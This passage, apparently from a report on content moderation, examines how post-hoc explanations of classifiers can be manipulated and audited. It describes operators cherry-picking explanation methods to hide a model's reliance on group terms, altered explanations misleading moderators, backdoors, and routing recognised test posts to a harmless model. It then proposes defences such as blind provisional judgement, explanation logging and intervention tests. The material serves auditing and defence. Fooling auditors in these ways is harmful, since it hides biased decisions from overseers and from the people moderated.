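Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that no after-the-fact explanation of a model's decision is uniquely correct, even when everyone can agree on what the model computes. An operator who wants to avoid complaints can therefore, without a sophisticated attack, try different methods and settings until one gives an explanation that nobody can contest.

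The max example has this ambiguity. At the point (1, 0.98), an operator could truthfully report either a gradient of (1, 0) or Shapley values of (0.51, 0.49). An operator who wanted to hide the model's use of x₂ could report the gradient, which gives x₂ a value of zero.

Fixing the method and its settings in advance, as ExpProof allows, takes away the operator's choice, but someone still has to justify the required method. The objection is weaker for narrower questions, such as whether replacing "immigrants" with "bankers" changes the score for a particular post. That question has a definite answer, although the tester still needs control edits to interpret it. The objection also matters less inside a company that wants to find its own model's faults, because nobody there gains from a convenient explanation.

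The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites further results showing that fairwashing remains possible even when everyone can see the predictions, as long as the auditor relies on explanations added afterwards. It also cites a result that detecting fairwashing is NP-hard under certain assumptions, so no known method is efficient in every case. Worst-case results don't rule out catching ordinary cheats, and an auditor who can submit test posts doesn't have to rely on the explanations alone.

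### Judging the post first

A platform can also change how people use explanations, for example by asking moderators for a provisional decision before showing them the explanation. A misleading highlight then can't affect their first reading, and the platform has a record of every time they change their decision.

The case for this rests mainly on how the attack works. The Snapchat study supports it only indirectly. Wrong explanations had little effect on moderators the researchers had told to judge the post itself.

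The procedure would probably use up the time that structured explanations saved at Snapchat. It also wouldn't help much with a coded insult that the moderator can't interpret alone. A platform might let moderators answer "unsure" provisionally and send those posts to someone who knows the dialect or community.

For appeals, the second moderator could decide without seeing the explanation that the first one saw.

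### Audits without explanations

A platform can withhold explanations for a random sample of posts and compare how often moderators overturn the model's decisions with and without them. Calabrese and colleagues used this kind of comparison at Snapchat, but as an experiment rather than a routine check for attacks.

A rare attack would be hard to find this way. In the earlier invented example, altered explanations raised the share of wrongly restored posts from 3% to 3.45%. Even if ordinary explanations had no effect on errors, the platform would need about 24,000 correctly flagged posts in each group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If it could single out the posts with altered explanations, where the rates were 12% and 3%, about 130 per group would be enough.

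It therefore makes sense to sample suspicious posts more heavily, such as pictures whose heatmap changes a lot after smoothing and posts on which normally similar tools disagree. This follows from how the attacks work, and the benefit would depend on how many altered posts these signals catch.

### Testing a sample of posts

Intervention tests have the best evidence behind them, from the horse classifier's source tag to the swapped group names in moderation models.

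For a sampled post, the tester can separately replace the highlighted words, replace a word that shouldn't matter under the platform's policy, and make a harmless control edit. Suppose the explanation highlights "vermin". If replacing "vermin" lowers the score from 0.94 to 0.92, while replacing "immigrants" lowers it to 0.30, the highlight is misleading. If replacing "town" with a synonym also lowers the score to 0.30, the model may be reacting to any change.

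A dishonest operator might recognise test posts and send them to a harmless model, as in the attack on LIME and SHAP. The test posts should therefore read like ordinary posts and reach the classifier the same way, from different accounts and at different times.

### Logging predictions and explanations separately

To detect changes in explanations, which accuracy doesn't measure, a platform can save the label, score and original explanation for each post, along with the versions of the model and the explanation tool. It can then run every new model on a fixed set of old posts and record how many labels changed and how much the explanations changed.

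Judging by what the experiments measured, logging heatmaps would have exposed Heo and colleagues' retrained models, and logging labels would have exposed Dimanov and colleagues' models. Legitimate updates can also change explanations, so reviewers should run an intervention test before concluding that a large change was an attack.

The log also exposes rewritten rationales, as long as whoever rewrites them can't edit the log. It won't catch a backdoor if none of the saved posts contain the trigger.

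### Reviewing overturned decisions

When an uploader's attack succeeds, the moderator overturns a correct label, so rechecking overturned labels finds these mistakes much faster than rechecking decisions at random. In the invented example, moderators wrongly restored 345 of 10,000 correctly flagged posts. An auditor who reread 345 random posts would expect to find about 12 of these mistakes, while one who reread the restored posts would find all 345. About 17% of the mistakes involved altered explanations, compared with 5% of all the posts.

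A real set of restored posts would also include many that the classifier had wrongly flagged, so the auditor would have more to read. The auditor should judge each post without its explanation, then check the explanations of the wrongly restored posts for a common pattern, such as highlights that always fall on the background.

This advantage applies only to attacks that make moderators overturn the model. If an operator hides the classifier's reliance on "immigrants" by highlighting "vermin", moderators will confirm the removal of the invented post, so it will not appear among the overturned decisions. Finding that fault requires intervention tests on confirmed removals as well.
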